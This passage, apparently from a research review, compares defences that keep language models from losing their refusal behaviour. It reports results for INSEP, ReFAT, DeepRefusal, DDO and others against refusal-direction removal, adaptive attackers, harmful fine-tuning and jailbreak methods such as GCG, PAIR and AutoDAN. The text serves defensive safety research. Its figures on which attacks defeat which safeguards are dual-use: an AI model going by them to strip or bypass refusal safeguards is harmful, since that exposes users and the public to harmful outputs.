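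| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

AMRA had the second-lowest harm but the lowest average score, because it often damaged the model. On Gemma-2-2B, only 17% of the edited model's answers addressed the question. The comparison used each method's default settings, which puts AMRA at a disadvantage, since Truong had tuned it separately for each model. Tuning raised its score on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.416 to 0.743, still below the 0.864 that INSEP scored with default settings.

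INSEP's lead is large, although its developers designed the test. They included the forced-opening attack, which INSEP trains against directly, but INSEP also came first on average without that attack, with 0.789 against 0.540 for ART. INSEP usually did little harm to the models' usefulness. On Qwen2.5-7B, the MMLU score stayed at 78% and over-refusal rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. The harm was greater on Phi-4, which refused about 22% of harmless prompts with INSEP.

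The results for attackers who adapt are less complete. When attackers of Llama-3.2-1B could estimate the refusal direction at more token positions, worst-case harm was 0.328 with INSEP and 0.795 without it. Training INSEP on five positions reduced the INSEP figure to 0.133. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who uses optimisation to find a new refusal direction in the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did in ordinary models. This omission is important because INSEP targets only the direction given by the averages.

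None of these defences gave much protection against an attacker who fine-tunes the model. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defence. With the other six, its score was between 0.705 and 0.790.

### Training refusal to survive without the direction

DeepRefusal, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), removes the refusal direction at random during training, as ReFAT does, rather than trying to hide it. The model therefore has to learn to rebuild its refusal from whatever remains.

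This approach could work even when the attacker has a perfect estimate of the refusal direction. Brugere and colleagues object that harmful and harmless activations stay separable, so the attacker can estimate a new direction after the model has learned to do without the old one. DeepRefusal's developers tested it on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, against one removal attack and several prompt-based ones. The INSEP comparison of seven defences included neither DeepRefusal nor DDO, which appeared after the experiments.

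Of the methods tested, ReFAT is the most similar to DeepRefusal. In the INSEP comparison, it left models more harmful on average than no defence. But Muhamed and colleagues found that the released ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B answered only 4.4% of harmful requests after simple removal. When they trained models with ReFAT themselves, the figure was 0% for Yi-1.5-9B and 57.6% for Mistral-7B. ReFAT's results evidently depend heavily on the model and the training settings, so its poor average is weak evidence against DeepRefusal.

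### Do these defences also stop jailbreak prompts?

Muhamed and colleagues tested several defended versions of Llama-3-8B against both jailbreak prompts and attempts to remove refusal. They refer to Representation Rerouting by its other name, Circuit Breakers. RepBend and Triplet-Adv also train the model to reorganise its activations.

| Attack success, Llama-3-8B | Simple removal | Handwritten prompts | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN |
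|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.1% | 2.9% | 27.7% | 55.1% | 0.4% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 37.5% | 0.0% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 38.8% | 0.2% |
| Representation Rerouting | 1.1% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 32.1% | 5.7% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 0.0% | 30.6% | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| Triplet-Adv | 7.7% | 20.9% | 22.2% | 43.6% | 20.8% |

Defences that make refusal harder to remove only sometimes help against jailbreak prompts. All five defences largely prevented simple removal of refusal. DDO also stopped nearly all the GCG suffixes, while ReFAT gave no net protection against them, although its developers had reported a clear improvement on the same model. Triplet-Adv made handwritten prompts and AutoDAN far more successful than they were against the undefended model. PAIR succeeded at least 30% of the time against every defence.

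Muhamed and colleagues suggest that DDO resists GCG because its decoy neurons partly restore the refusal signal that a suffix suppresses. This seems inconsistent with the design, because the decoys are at right angles to the refusal direction and shrink when the refusal signal does. A simpler explanation is that the optimisation also rewards the model for refusing harmful requests and starting its replies with a refusal word. The group could test this by attacking a version trained with those rewards but without the simulated removal attack.

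INSEP was tested against only one attack of this kind, the forced opening. On Qwen2.5-7B, the harm score under that attack fell from 0.101 to 0.062 when INSEP's training included no forced openings, and to 0.022 when it did. Reducing separability may therefore help a little, but about half of the improvement came from training on the attack itself.
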